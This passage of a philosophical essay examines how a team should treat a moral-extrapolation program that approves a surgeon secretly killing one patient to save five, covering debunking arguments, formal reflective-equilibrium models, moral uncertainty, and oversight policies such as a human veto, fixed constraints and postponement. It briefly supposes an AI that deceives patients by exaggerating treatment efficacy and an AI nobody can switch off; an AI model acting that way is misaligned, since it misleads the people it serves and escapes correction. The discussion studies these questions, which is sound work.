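| She would quite likely have it even if it is mistaken | 90% | 50% | 64% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Each rate changes by 40 points, but the change in false positives weakens the evidence much more, because its strength depends on the ratio between the rates. That ratio falls from 9:1 to 5:1 in the second row and to 9:5 in the third. Yeo proves that the same holds whenever a person starts out treating the intuition as some evidence for its content.

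Yeo models the effects of wording, order and culture as evidence that we could easily have had different intuitions, which is the weaker sort of challenge. Greene's explanation, if it were true, would be more damaging than the experiments on wording, because an alarm that went off at every killing, justified or not, would raise the false positive rate.

Ana should lower her confidence only if she had trusted the intuition too much. If she had already assumed a false positive rate of 50%, her confidence was 64% from the start, and the explanation gives her no reason to change it. Yeo also describes a case in which the explanation should make someone more confident. Someone who had thought that people would hardly ever have the intuition even when it was correct, and then learned that half of them would, had given it too little weight.

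Yeo thinks debunkers are entitled to claim only that people should lower their confidence by some amount, though they often conclude that people should suspend judgment. In the last row of the table, the intuition is worthless as evidence, but Ana's confidence only returns to the 50% she started with. To go lower, she would need to believe that people are more likely to have the intuition when it is mistaken than when it is correct. Yeo knows of no real moral intuition like that, and gives the example of one planted by an evil demon who understands morality perfectly and wants to mislead us. So a debunking explanation could persuade Ana to stop using the surgeon as an objection to the program, but she would also need a reason to trust the program to believe that the surgeon acts rightly.

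Ana should also avoid counting one explanation twice. Yeo accepts an argument that what we learn about a mental process makes its evolutionary history redundant. If psychologists had already measured how often Greene's alarm misfires, Ana would learn nothing more about its reliability from Singer's account of its origin.

Critics of debunking can reply that evolution may have favored moral beliefs that helped people survive, and that because survival is generally good, evolved beliefs will tend to be true. Yeo's formula can accommodate this reply. It seems a reasonable defense of the ordinary aversion to killing, but it helps much less with the secret transplant, where killing the visitor leaves more people alive. Supporters of the reply usually admit that survival and moral truth are only loosely connected, and in this case the connection seems to fail to hold.

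### Imagining the wrong hospital

Rosenqvist prefers a different explanation, which doesn't require distrusting moral intuitions. He thinks people who condemn the surgeon may have a correct intuition, but about a different case from the one described.

He illustrates this with a story by the philosopher Brian Weatherson. Jack and Jill hold up traffic by arguing in the fast lane, so a driver called Craig shoots them both. The story ends with the claim that Craig did the right thing. Readers can't easily imagine that part, and picture an ordinary murder instead. Rosenqvist calls this misimagining. Readers fill in whatever details seem natural, and these can replace the ones the author stipulated. In the same way, someone who reads about the secret transplant may picture a real hospital, with the usual risk of discovery, and condemn a killing that a utilitarian would condemn too.

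This resembles James Wood Bailey's earlier suggestion that people unconsciously apply moral principles, perhaps utilitarian ones, together with everything they know about the real world. Rosenqvist doubts that intuitions work this way in general. If we imagine an alien that suffers far more than any human could, most of us think it should get extra help, even though we have no knowledge of such creatures to apply.

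If readers are misimagining the transplant, a story that makes the stipulations easier to picture should weaken their condemnation. Rosenqvist offers two such stories, both stranger than the original. In the first, civilization has collapsed, and a doctor called Sarah runs an automated hospital in a wasteland, cut off from the outside world. Her robots never make mistakes, and the six patients are the last who will ever arrive. In the second, Sarah and the patients are on a platform in empty space, and the universe will end in ten minutes. She can kill one patient to give the other five nine pleasant minutes, but he would otherwise have had nine pleasant minutes himself.

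Rosenqvist finds that his own intuition changes, and he thinks Sarah should operate in both stories. He expects even committed opponents of utilitarianism to at least feel less sure. But he admits that his utilitarian beliefs may have affected his reactions, and he hasn't tested anyone else's. The experiments on plausibility make it likely that misimagining contributes something to the condemnation, but so far the only evidence that it explains the condemnation is Rosenqvist's report of his own reactions.

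The team could easily ask more people, but it would have to be careful, because these stories change more than how easy the case is to picture. On the platform, the person killed loses nine minutes of life instead of forty years. In the wasteland, the extra lives may seem more precious because so few people are left. Rosenqvist accepts that such differences could explain a change in people's judgments, but replies that readers also add unstated details to the original. To test whether the setting matters, the team could write a second wasteland story in which more patients arrive later and hear what Sarah did. If people are just as lenient about that one, the wasteland rather than the secrecy has softened their judgment.

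Good results from such a test would help the program more than Greene's alarm theory could, because they would show that people agree with the program once they have the right case in mind. There would then be no intuition left to explain away.

### The same argument against the program

A defender who attacks the origins of one intuition exposes her own intuitions to the same attack. Lenman (2015), in *Scepticism about Intuition*, makes this objection to Singer, who describes his utilitarian approach as "more reasoned" than one based on intuitions. But Singer relies on the judgment that five deaths are worse than one. He calls this a rational intuition and thinks evolution doesn't explain it, since natural selection would not have made us care about humanity in general.

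Lenman doubts this. A reputation for kindness can be useful, so general benevolence may have benefited the people who had it. And if our ancestors rarely met outsiders, a simple concern for everyone they met might have evolved more easily than one that excluded strangers. An evolutionary origin would then discredit sympathy for the five patients as much as horror at killing the visitor.

The program's credibility comes largely from matching people's judgments in 200 realistic cases, and evolution and upbringing shaped those judgments too. If the defender dismisses all intuitions with such origins, she also dismisses most of the evidence for the program. She needs an explanation that discredits the judgment about the surgeon but leaves most of the 200 others credible.

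Such explanations do exist. Lenman imagines being a subject in Wheatley and Haidt's hypnosis experiment. He feels uneasy on hearing that someone's brother often gives money to charity, makes up a reason to disapprove, and then learns that hypnosis had made the word "often" trigger his disgust. A sensible person would drop the judgment about the brother but would have no reason to give up their other moral beliefs.

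But Lenman also warns that how plausible we find a debunking explanation may depend on what we already believe. An atheist may like the idea that religion is a by-product of our capacity for romantic love. A religious believer may prefer to think that our ancestors evolved to reason well and then found good reasons to believe in God. Similarly, a utilitarian will be quick to conclude that the horror at killing the visitor is just an alarm.

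Tedesco (2011), in *Intuitions and the Demands of Consequentialism*, looks for a way to resolve this kind of stalemate. He starts with an example from Sobel, in which Joe has two healthy kidneys and Sally will die without one of them. Critics complain that utilitarianism demands too much of Joe. Sobel replies that any theory that lets Joe refuse demands even more of Sally, who has to die. The critics can answer only by assuming that the losses a theory requires matter more than the losses it allows, which utilitarians deny.

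Tedesco thinks utilitarians make a similar assumption when they demand a reason for that distinction. Kagan makes this demand of moral distinctions in general. The philosopher Brad Hooker holds that some intuitions are credible before anyone argues for them, since arguments have to start somewhere. Neither can refute the other without assuming his own method. Tedesco tries to settle the dispute with Greene's brain scans, which suggested that the footbridge case engages emotion more than the switch case does. He concludes that our intuitions are partly a residue of our biology and culture, so we should examine them before relying on them.

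This is sensible advice, but it doesn't favor the program. The scans can't show whether an emotional response to pushing a man off a bridge is a mistake, and Kahane has challenged the wider claim that careful thought leads to utilitarian answers. If we should examine intuitions because of where they come from, we should also examine the intuition that five deaths are worse than one.

### Weighing everything together

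Wide reflective equilibrium can accommodate all of this, because a person's background theories can include beliefs about where her judgments came from. Singer has complained that a method that includes everything is "close to vacuous". If two people can follow the method and reach opposite conclusions about the surgeon, we can reasonably ask what the method contributes.

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into a formal model that a computer can run. The model begins with a fixed list of sentences on a topic and a set of arguments that link them. A simulated person starts out accepting some of the sentences, which are her initial commitments. She then looks for a theory, which is a consistent set of principles from the same list. The model scores her position in three ways:

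- **Account** measures how well her theory fits her current commitments. It falls if the theory contradicts a commitment, fails to imply one, or implies something that she doesn't accept.
- **Systematicity** measures how much the theory covers with how little. It rises with the number of sentences the theory implies and falls with the number of principles.
- **Faithfulness** measures how many of her initial commitments she has kept. It falls when she drops or denies one, but adding new commitments costs nothing.

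The total score is a weighted sum of the three. She picks the theory that scores best given her commitments, then the commitments that score best given that theory, and repeats until neither changes. She is in full equilibrium if no other position scores higher and her theory implies exactly her commitments. In one set of 500 runs from random starting points, 95% ended in a position with the highest possible score, and three-quarters of those were full equilibria.

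*Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023) gives an example with weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. A simulated person begins with three judgments: a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, a bystander may divert a trolley from five workmen toward one, and a bystander must not push a man off a footbridge to save five. The person then adopts the principle that we must let five people die if saving them requires killing one. This principle implies the first and third judgments but contradicts the second, so the person decides that diverting the trolley is wrong.

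The program's defenders want people to give up an awkward judgment for a principle that fits their other judgments, as happens here. But in this case the principle forbids killing, and it would condemn the surgeon.

Background theories enter the model through the arguments that link sentences. For example, a theory about trust might link a sentence about patients' fear to one about what doctors may do. Debunking explanations are harder to include because faithfulness measures how many initial commitments a person keeps, so a judgment that came from hypnosis gets the same weight as one she has tested for years. To represent what she learns from a debunking explanation, a modeler would have to remove the judgment from her starting list or give each judgment its own weight, perhaps using rates like Yeo's.

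Freivogel also used the model to test whether people with different starting points end up agreeing. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments and two starting points for each. In 2,444 pairs, each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of those pairs (about 27%) the two equilibria were the same. Other pairs moved closer together without reaching the same position. Across all the pairs that reached at least one full equilibrium, only 7% of the initial positions were compatible, meaning that a person could accept both without contradiction, compared with 31% of the final positions.

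In another test, he ran every possible starting point for 30 sets of arguments. Each set had 2,186 starting points, which typically led to only 22 different full equilibria, so reflection ruled out most combinations of beliefs. But in all 30 sets, every sentence was part of some equilibrium, and its denial was part of another.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a separate model and found that it is surprisingly hard for a community to settle on a small number of equilibria, even when each member is certain to reach one. Neither model predicts what real people would do. Freivogel's simulated people, for example, judge seven random sentences and never talk to each other. But the results make it unsafe to assume that careful reflection will lead everyone to the same view of the surgeon. Freivogel also found that giving systematicity more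 weight makes the final positions more compatible. People who all like simple theories may therefore agree because they share that preference, whether or not they are right.

### What makes support independent

Any theory the team brings in will probably rest on intuitions too, but it matters which ones. A theory based on judgments about promises and scarce medicine can still provide independent evidence about killing. A theory provides no such evidence if the only reason to accept it is that it gives the desired answer about the surgeon.

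The team can look for other evidence that someone could accept whatever she thought about the disputed case. Lenman's hypnosis example offers such evidence, because a recording of the session would convince people who approve of the brother's donations as well as people who don't. Singer's account of violence only partly rests on evidence of this kind. Anthropologists can study how our ancestors fought without taking sides on the surgeon case, but many of Singer's critics reject his further claim that close-range violence has no special moral importance.

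The theory should also have made a prediction before the conflict was found, since an excuse the team invents afterwards counts for little. If the conflict is already known, the team can still use the theory to predict a result nobody has seen yet. If personal force drives the condemnation, people should object less when the surgeon presses a button and a machine kills the visitor in another room. If people are misimagining the case, they should give different answers to the two wasteland stories. A theory of why the program is right can also predict, for example, which way people's opinions about a new dilemma will move as they reflect.

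Finally, the explanation should cover undisputed cases. Primality explains why the Pebblesorters reject 8 and 9 as well as why they should reject 1,957. Greene's alarm explains undisputed cases less well. People condemn the judge who secretly arranges an innocent man's execution, though he uses no personal force, and they don't object when surgeons cut patients open. To explain why we object to operating on the visitor but not on ordinary patients, a defender of the program has to add that only ordinary patients agree to surgery and expect to benefit from it. But most people think consent and benefit help make an operation right or wrong, so the more accurately she explains the reaction, the more it looks like a response to something that matters.

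## What to do while the conflict is unresolved

Even a good supporting theory will probably leave the team unsure about the surgeon, and people may want to use the program long before anyone settles the question. Until then, what the team should do with the verdict depends on how likely each possible mistake is and how bad it would be.

### Believing a verdict and acting on it

Suppose the program recommends some drastic act, and the team thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the program is right. If it is, the act does 10 units of good, and if it isn't, the act does 100 units of harm. The expected value of acting is the average of the two results, weighted by their probabilities:

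0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23

Refraining has a value of 0, so the team should refrain even though it thinks the verdict is probably correct. With these stakes, acting makes sense only if the team is more than about 91% sure. People can therefore have good reason not to follow a procedure that is more likely to be right than wrong.

Now suppose that if the team waits, it will lose 1 but find out for certain whether the program is right. There is a 0.7 chance that it will then act and gain 10. Otherwise it will refrain and lose nothing more. The expected value of waiting is therefore 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6, which is better than acting now or refraining for good.

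Moral inquiry rarely produces certainty. If a year of study gives the right answer 90% of the time, waiting is worth only 2.3, because the team will sometimes act on a false "yes". If the study is 75% reliable, a "yes" raises the team's confidence only to 87.5%, which is below the 91% it needs to act. The team would then refrain whatever the result, and the year would be wasted.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, work through a similar case in which the leader of a foundation has $10 million to spend on either malaria prevention or better conditions for hens. She is 99% sure that the hens' conditions have no moral value, but if they do, helping the hens is by far the better choice. She should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million to learn for certain whether they do. She should pay up to $2.3 million for philosophical research that is right 90% of the time, about $300,000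 if it is right 75% of the time, and nothing if it is right 70% of the time.

These calculations treat a moral question like a bet. That may seem odd, because killing the visitor doesn't have a 30% chance of being wrong in the way that a die has a chance of landing on six. MacAskill and colleagues reply with an example from mathematics. The thousandth digit of π either is or isn't a 7, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay no more than 10 cents for a bet that wins a dollar if it is. This seems a good defense of the 0.7. The 10 and the 100 are much harder to justify, because how bad a wrongful killing is compared with four lost lives is itself a moral question.

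### Confining the program to tested cases

The simplest policy is to follow the program in the kinds of cases where the team has tested it and ignore it elsewhere. Whether or not this limit is justified in principle, it keeps anyone from acting on the program's approval of the secret transplant.

But somebody still has to decide what to do in cases outside the limit, and most people will fall back on their intuitions. So in practice, confining the program has the same effect as accepting the intuition about the surgeon. If the program was right, the policy results in a net loss of four lives each time such a case arises.

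Ideally, the program would flag untested cases itself. Yudkowsky wanted a young AI not to guess when people's extrapolated wishes became too unpredictable or contradictory. It should leave the problem open and call a programmer, or shut itself down in an orderly way. This is a sensible rule for cases the program has difficulty resolving, but Program R has no difficulty with the secret transplant. It adds up its points, gets +3 and approves, so the team would have to notice for itself that this case was unlike the 200.

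### Weighing moral views by credence

The team could instead let each moral view's influence depend on its credence, or how probable the team thinks the view is. MacAskill and colleagues defend a version of this policy. They average the strength of the reasons for each option across moral views, weighting each view by its credence, and choose the option with the highest average. They argue for this method only where strengths of reasons can be compared across views, and have other methods for cases where they can't.

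They reject the simpler rule of following the most probable theory. Sophie can kill one person to save ten. She gives 60% credence to utilitarianism, which permits the killing, and 40% to a theory that forbids it, so under the rule she should kill. Then she realizes that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and gives each 30%. The theory that forbids killing is now the most probable, so under the rule she should not kill, although she is as confident as before that killing is permissible. The team faces the same problem with the principle of saving the most lives, which could be the most probable single principle even if the surgeon probably acts wrongly.

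Weighing by credence avoids this, but it requires a common scale. MacAskill and colleagues imagine that ordinary morality treats killing as 1,000 times as bad as letting die, and that a rival view treats them as equally bad. The rival could mean that letting someone die is as terrible as ordinary morality takes killing to be. Or it could mean that killing is as minor as ordinary morality takes letting die to be. Applied to the surgeon, their figures give these results:

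| Moral view | Killing the visitor | Letting five die | Advantage of killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary morality | −1,000 | −5 | −995 |
| Letting die is as bad as killing is ordinarily thought to be | −1,000 | −5,000 | +4,000 |
| Killing is only as bad as letting die is ordinarily thought to be | −1 | −5 | +4 |

If the team divides its credence between ordinary morality and the view in the second row, it should favor the killing once it gives that view more than about 20%. For the view in the third row, the threshold is 99.6%. Both rival views imply that the surgeon should operate, so the team can't use the program's verdict to determine which scale to use.

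A theory with very high stakes can also dominate all the others. In another example from the book, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that does somebody a little harm. He has 99% confidence in utilitarianism and 1% in a view that lying is absolutely wrong. If "absolutely wrong" means infinitely bad, the expected value of lying is minus infinity, and Doug has to let ten people die because of a view he is almost certain is false.

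A 1% credence in an absolute ban on killing would rule out the surgeon's act in the same way. Critics of the program shouldn't welcome that result, because the ban would also forbid killing one person to save a million. And if someone also gives even a tiny credence to a view on which failing to rescue people is infinitely wrong, refraining comes out infinitely bad too, and the calculation gives no answer.

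MacAskill and colleagues point out that infinite stakes cause the same trouble outside ethics, for example if there is a small chance that only churchgoers reach an infinitely good heaven. They expect one solution to work for both, but admit that nobody has found a fully satisfactory one. They also suggest that an absolutist theory might only rank options, without measuring how much worse one is than another. Doug could then combine the theories using a points system like those in some elections. This removes the infinity, but an absolutist would object that it also removes her main claim, that no number of lives can justify the lie.

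### A parliament of extrapolated selves

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2009 that a person who is unsure about morality should imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the probability the person gives it. The delegates debate, make deals and vote. In an extrapolation procedure, the delegates can be the many simulated versions of one person.

If 70 of 100 such delegates approve of the surgeon and 30 condemn him, the 70 win a vote on this case alone. But if the delegates are also dividing up a hospital budget, the 30 might offer their votes on the budget in return for a ban on killing patients. The 70 could well accept, because the budget affects thousands of lives and secret transplants hardly ever happen. A parliament can thus protect something a minority cares about intensely. It also prevents one absolutist from dictating to everyone else, since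 she has only one vote however bad she thinks killing is.

The result depends heavily on what else is on the agenda, though, and the delegates all come from the same extrapolation. If the program wrongly removes every simulated self's horror at killing, no delegate will bargain on the visitor's behalf. A parliament therefore handles disagreement among reasonable extrapolations well, but it does little to correct a fault they share.

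### Giving a person a veto

A human with a veto, such as Yudkowsky's Last Judge, could catch such a fault. The judge could stop the AI but not change what it would do. Yudkowsky wrote, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." If the judge stopped the program, the programmers could try a different starting point, such as an imaginary civilization of unusually nice people. Yudkowsky thought they should get about three tries, because someone who can look through sixteen outcomes and pick a favorite is steering. A team that kept rebuilding its program until it got a verdict against the surgeon would also be steering.

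A reviewer with a veto may block correct verdicts if her intuitions are unreliable in exactly the disputed cases, but without her, nothing stops a badly specified program. Choosing someone wise doesn't help much, because the experience that makes her wise also comes from realistic cases. Her approval wouldn't show that the program was correct either, since people can endorse mistakes.

The earlier example can show the value of having a reviewer. The program still has a 0.7 chance of being right. The last two columns give the expected value for two sets of stakes.

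| Reviewer | Correct verdicts she allows | Mistaken verdicts she allows | Gain of 10 or loss of 100 | Gain of 100 or loss of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | −23 | 67 |
| Horrified by nearly everything | 10% | 10% | −2.3 | 6.7 |
| Often able to tell the difference | 70% | 5% | 3.4 | 48.9 |

When a mistaken verdict would do far more harm than a correct one would do good, even the reviewer who can't tell them apart prevents most of the damage. But the team would do slightly better to ignore the program, since ignoring it has a value of 0. At these stakes, the program is worth using only if the reviewer allows correct verdicts more than about 4.3 times as often as mistaken ones. When the stakes are reversed, even the good reviewer does more harm than good, because she blocks 30% of the correct verdicts.

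Letting a mistaken verdict through is worse than blocking a correct one when the harm would be great and permanent, as it would be if an AI reorganized every hospital around secret killings. The reverse is true when people are already doing serious harm and could easily undo the recommended change. Yudkowsky suggests that later generations may look back with horror on keeping chimpanzees in cages. If the program's verdict was that this is wrong and the reviewer rejected it as silly, the chimpanzees would stay caged. Zoos that followed the verdict could reopen the exhibit if it turned out to be mistaken.

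Yudkowsky's draft rules for CEV are similarly asymmetric. They require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. He imagines that people's distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. That is a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. He added that these rules might not belong in the first version of the AI, because they could make it too hard to correct the programmers' choices. In the surgeon case, such a rule would have the team treat the program's approval of a killing with more suspicion than a new prohibition. A defender can reply that operating also prevents something, namely five deaths. The rule works only if the team has already decided that killing counts as acting and letting die does not.

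One compromise is to let the reviewer delay a verdict but not reject it permanently. She could block the killing for a year and ask the program's defenders to explain what ordinary people had missed. Critics would have more time to find mistakes in the verdict, and it could still be accepted later if it was correct. But the delay shouldn't expire automatically. Yudkowsky's general safety rule is to trust nothing until you see that it works better than you do, and nobody has yet found a way to check this in cases like the surgeon's.

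### Fixed constraints

In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose limits that even extrapolated wishes may not override. They want an AI to solve people's problems, but only by accurate, honest and lawful means. The AI would rule out every option that involves lying, however much good the lie would do, before comparing the rest. If no acceptable option is left, it can always decline the request.

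Their example is an AI that discovers it can get patients to follow a treatment more faithfully by exaggerating how well the treatment works. An AI guided by CEV would tell this lie if it concluded that idealized humanity endorsed the lie. An AI under fixed constraints could choose carefully what to emphasize, as an honest doctor does, but it couldn't deceive the patients.

Requiring an AI to act lawfully would stop it from helping the surgeon, who is committing a murder and hiding it from the courts. But Kazeev and Phan measure the rule of law by whether officials apply the rules predictably and equally to everyone, whatever the rules are. An organ lottery like Harris's could meet that standard if the authorities published its rules and followed them. Kazeev and Phan would keep separate safety limits for lawful but harmful actions. To protect the visitor under any law, the team would have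 to make one of those limits an explicit ban on killing patients.

The team would also need its own reasons for the ban. Kazeev and Phan anticipate the objection that their limits are just Western values, and answer that each limit has a standard other than popular opinion. For example, researchers can check an AI's factual claims against the facts. They have no similar way to check whether a surgeon may kill one person to save five, so the ban would rest largely on the disputed intuition. The team could still adopt the ban as a precaution, since someone who thinks the intuition is only 30% likely to be correct may have good reason not to act against it.

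Yudkowsky refused to build a list of rights into CEV because he expected that if he wrote down ten, he would get at least three wrong. An American list from 1800, for example, might well have included a ban on interracial marriage. This is a strong argument against long lists and against rules that nobody can change. It has less force against a ban on killing patients, because a mistaken ban would do harm only in the rare cases where killing a patient would be right.

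The team should also prefer constraints on acts to constraints on outcomes. The surgeon can obey a rule against killing, but not the safer-sounding rule that nobody may end up worse off, because the visitor dies if he operates and five patients die if he doesn't.

### Postponing what cannot be undone

Waiting was the best option in the example at the start, and Soares (2022), in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, recommends it for humanity as a whole. He thinks that whoever develops very powerful AI should make no lasting decisions about the future until they have ended the period in which such technology could destroy everyone. They should then hand those decisions to a process that leaves room for moral progress. Soares thinks it would be a tragedy to fix our morals in place for all time, just as it would have been if the Romans had done so with theirs. He would prefer a short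 period of reflection to a long one if it were enough.

Under this policy, the team could publish the program's verdict on the surgeon and let people argue about it for decades, as long as nobody gave the program control over anything permanent. If the arguments eventually supported the program's verdict, people could still change the rules for surgeons.

Soares accepts that a small group may have to take a drastic step to end the danger, so some of the largest decisions might come before the reflection meant to guide them. One reader also objected that no process is neutral, because whoever decides whose values count and how those values may develop has already influenced the result. That seems right, but some processes are much easier to correct than others. A council that can reverse its decisions leaves later generations more freedom than an AI that nobody can switch off, even if the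 same people designed both.

Postponement also has to produce knowledge. If a century of debate about the surgeon only repeats the same intuitions, it is like the study that was right 75% of the time, and the team will be no more ready to act. Meanwhile, some people may die whom a correct verdict would have saved.

Finally, the policy works better for general rules than for single cases. A country can put off deciding whether to permit secret transplants until moral philosophy improves, but the surgeon's five patients will die if he waits. Whether he kills the visitor or lets the five die, he can't undo it.
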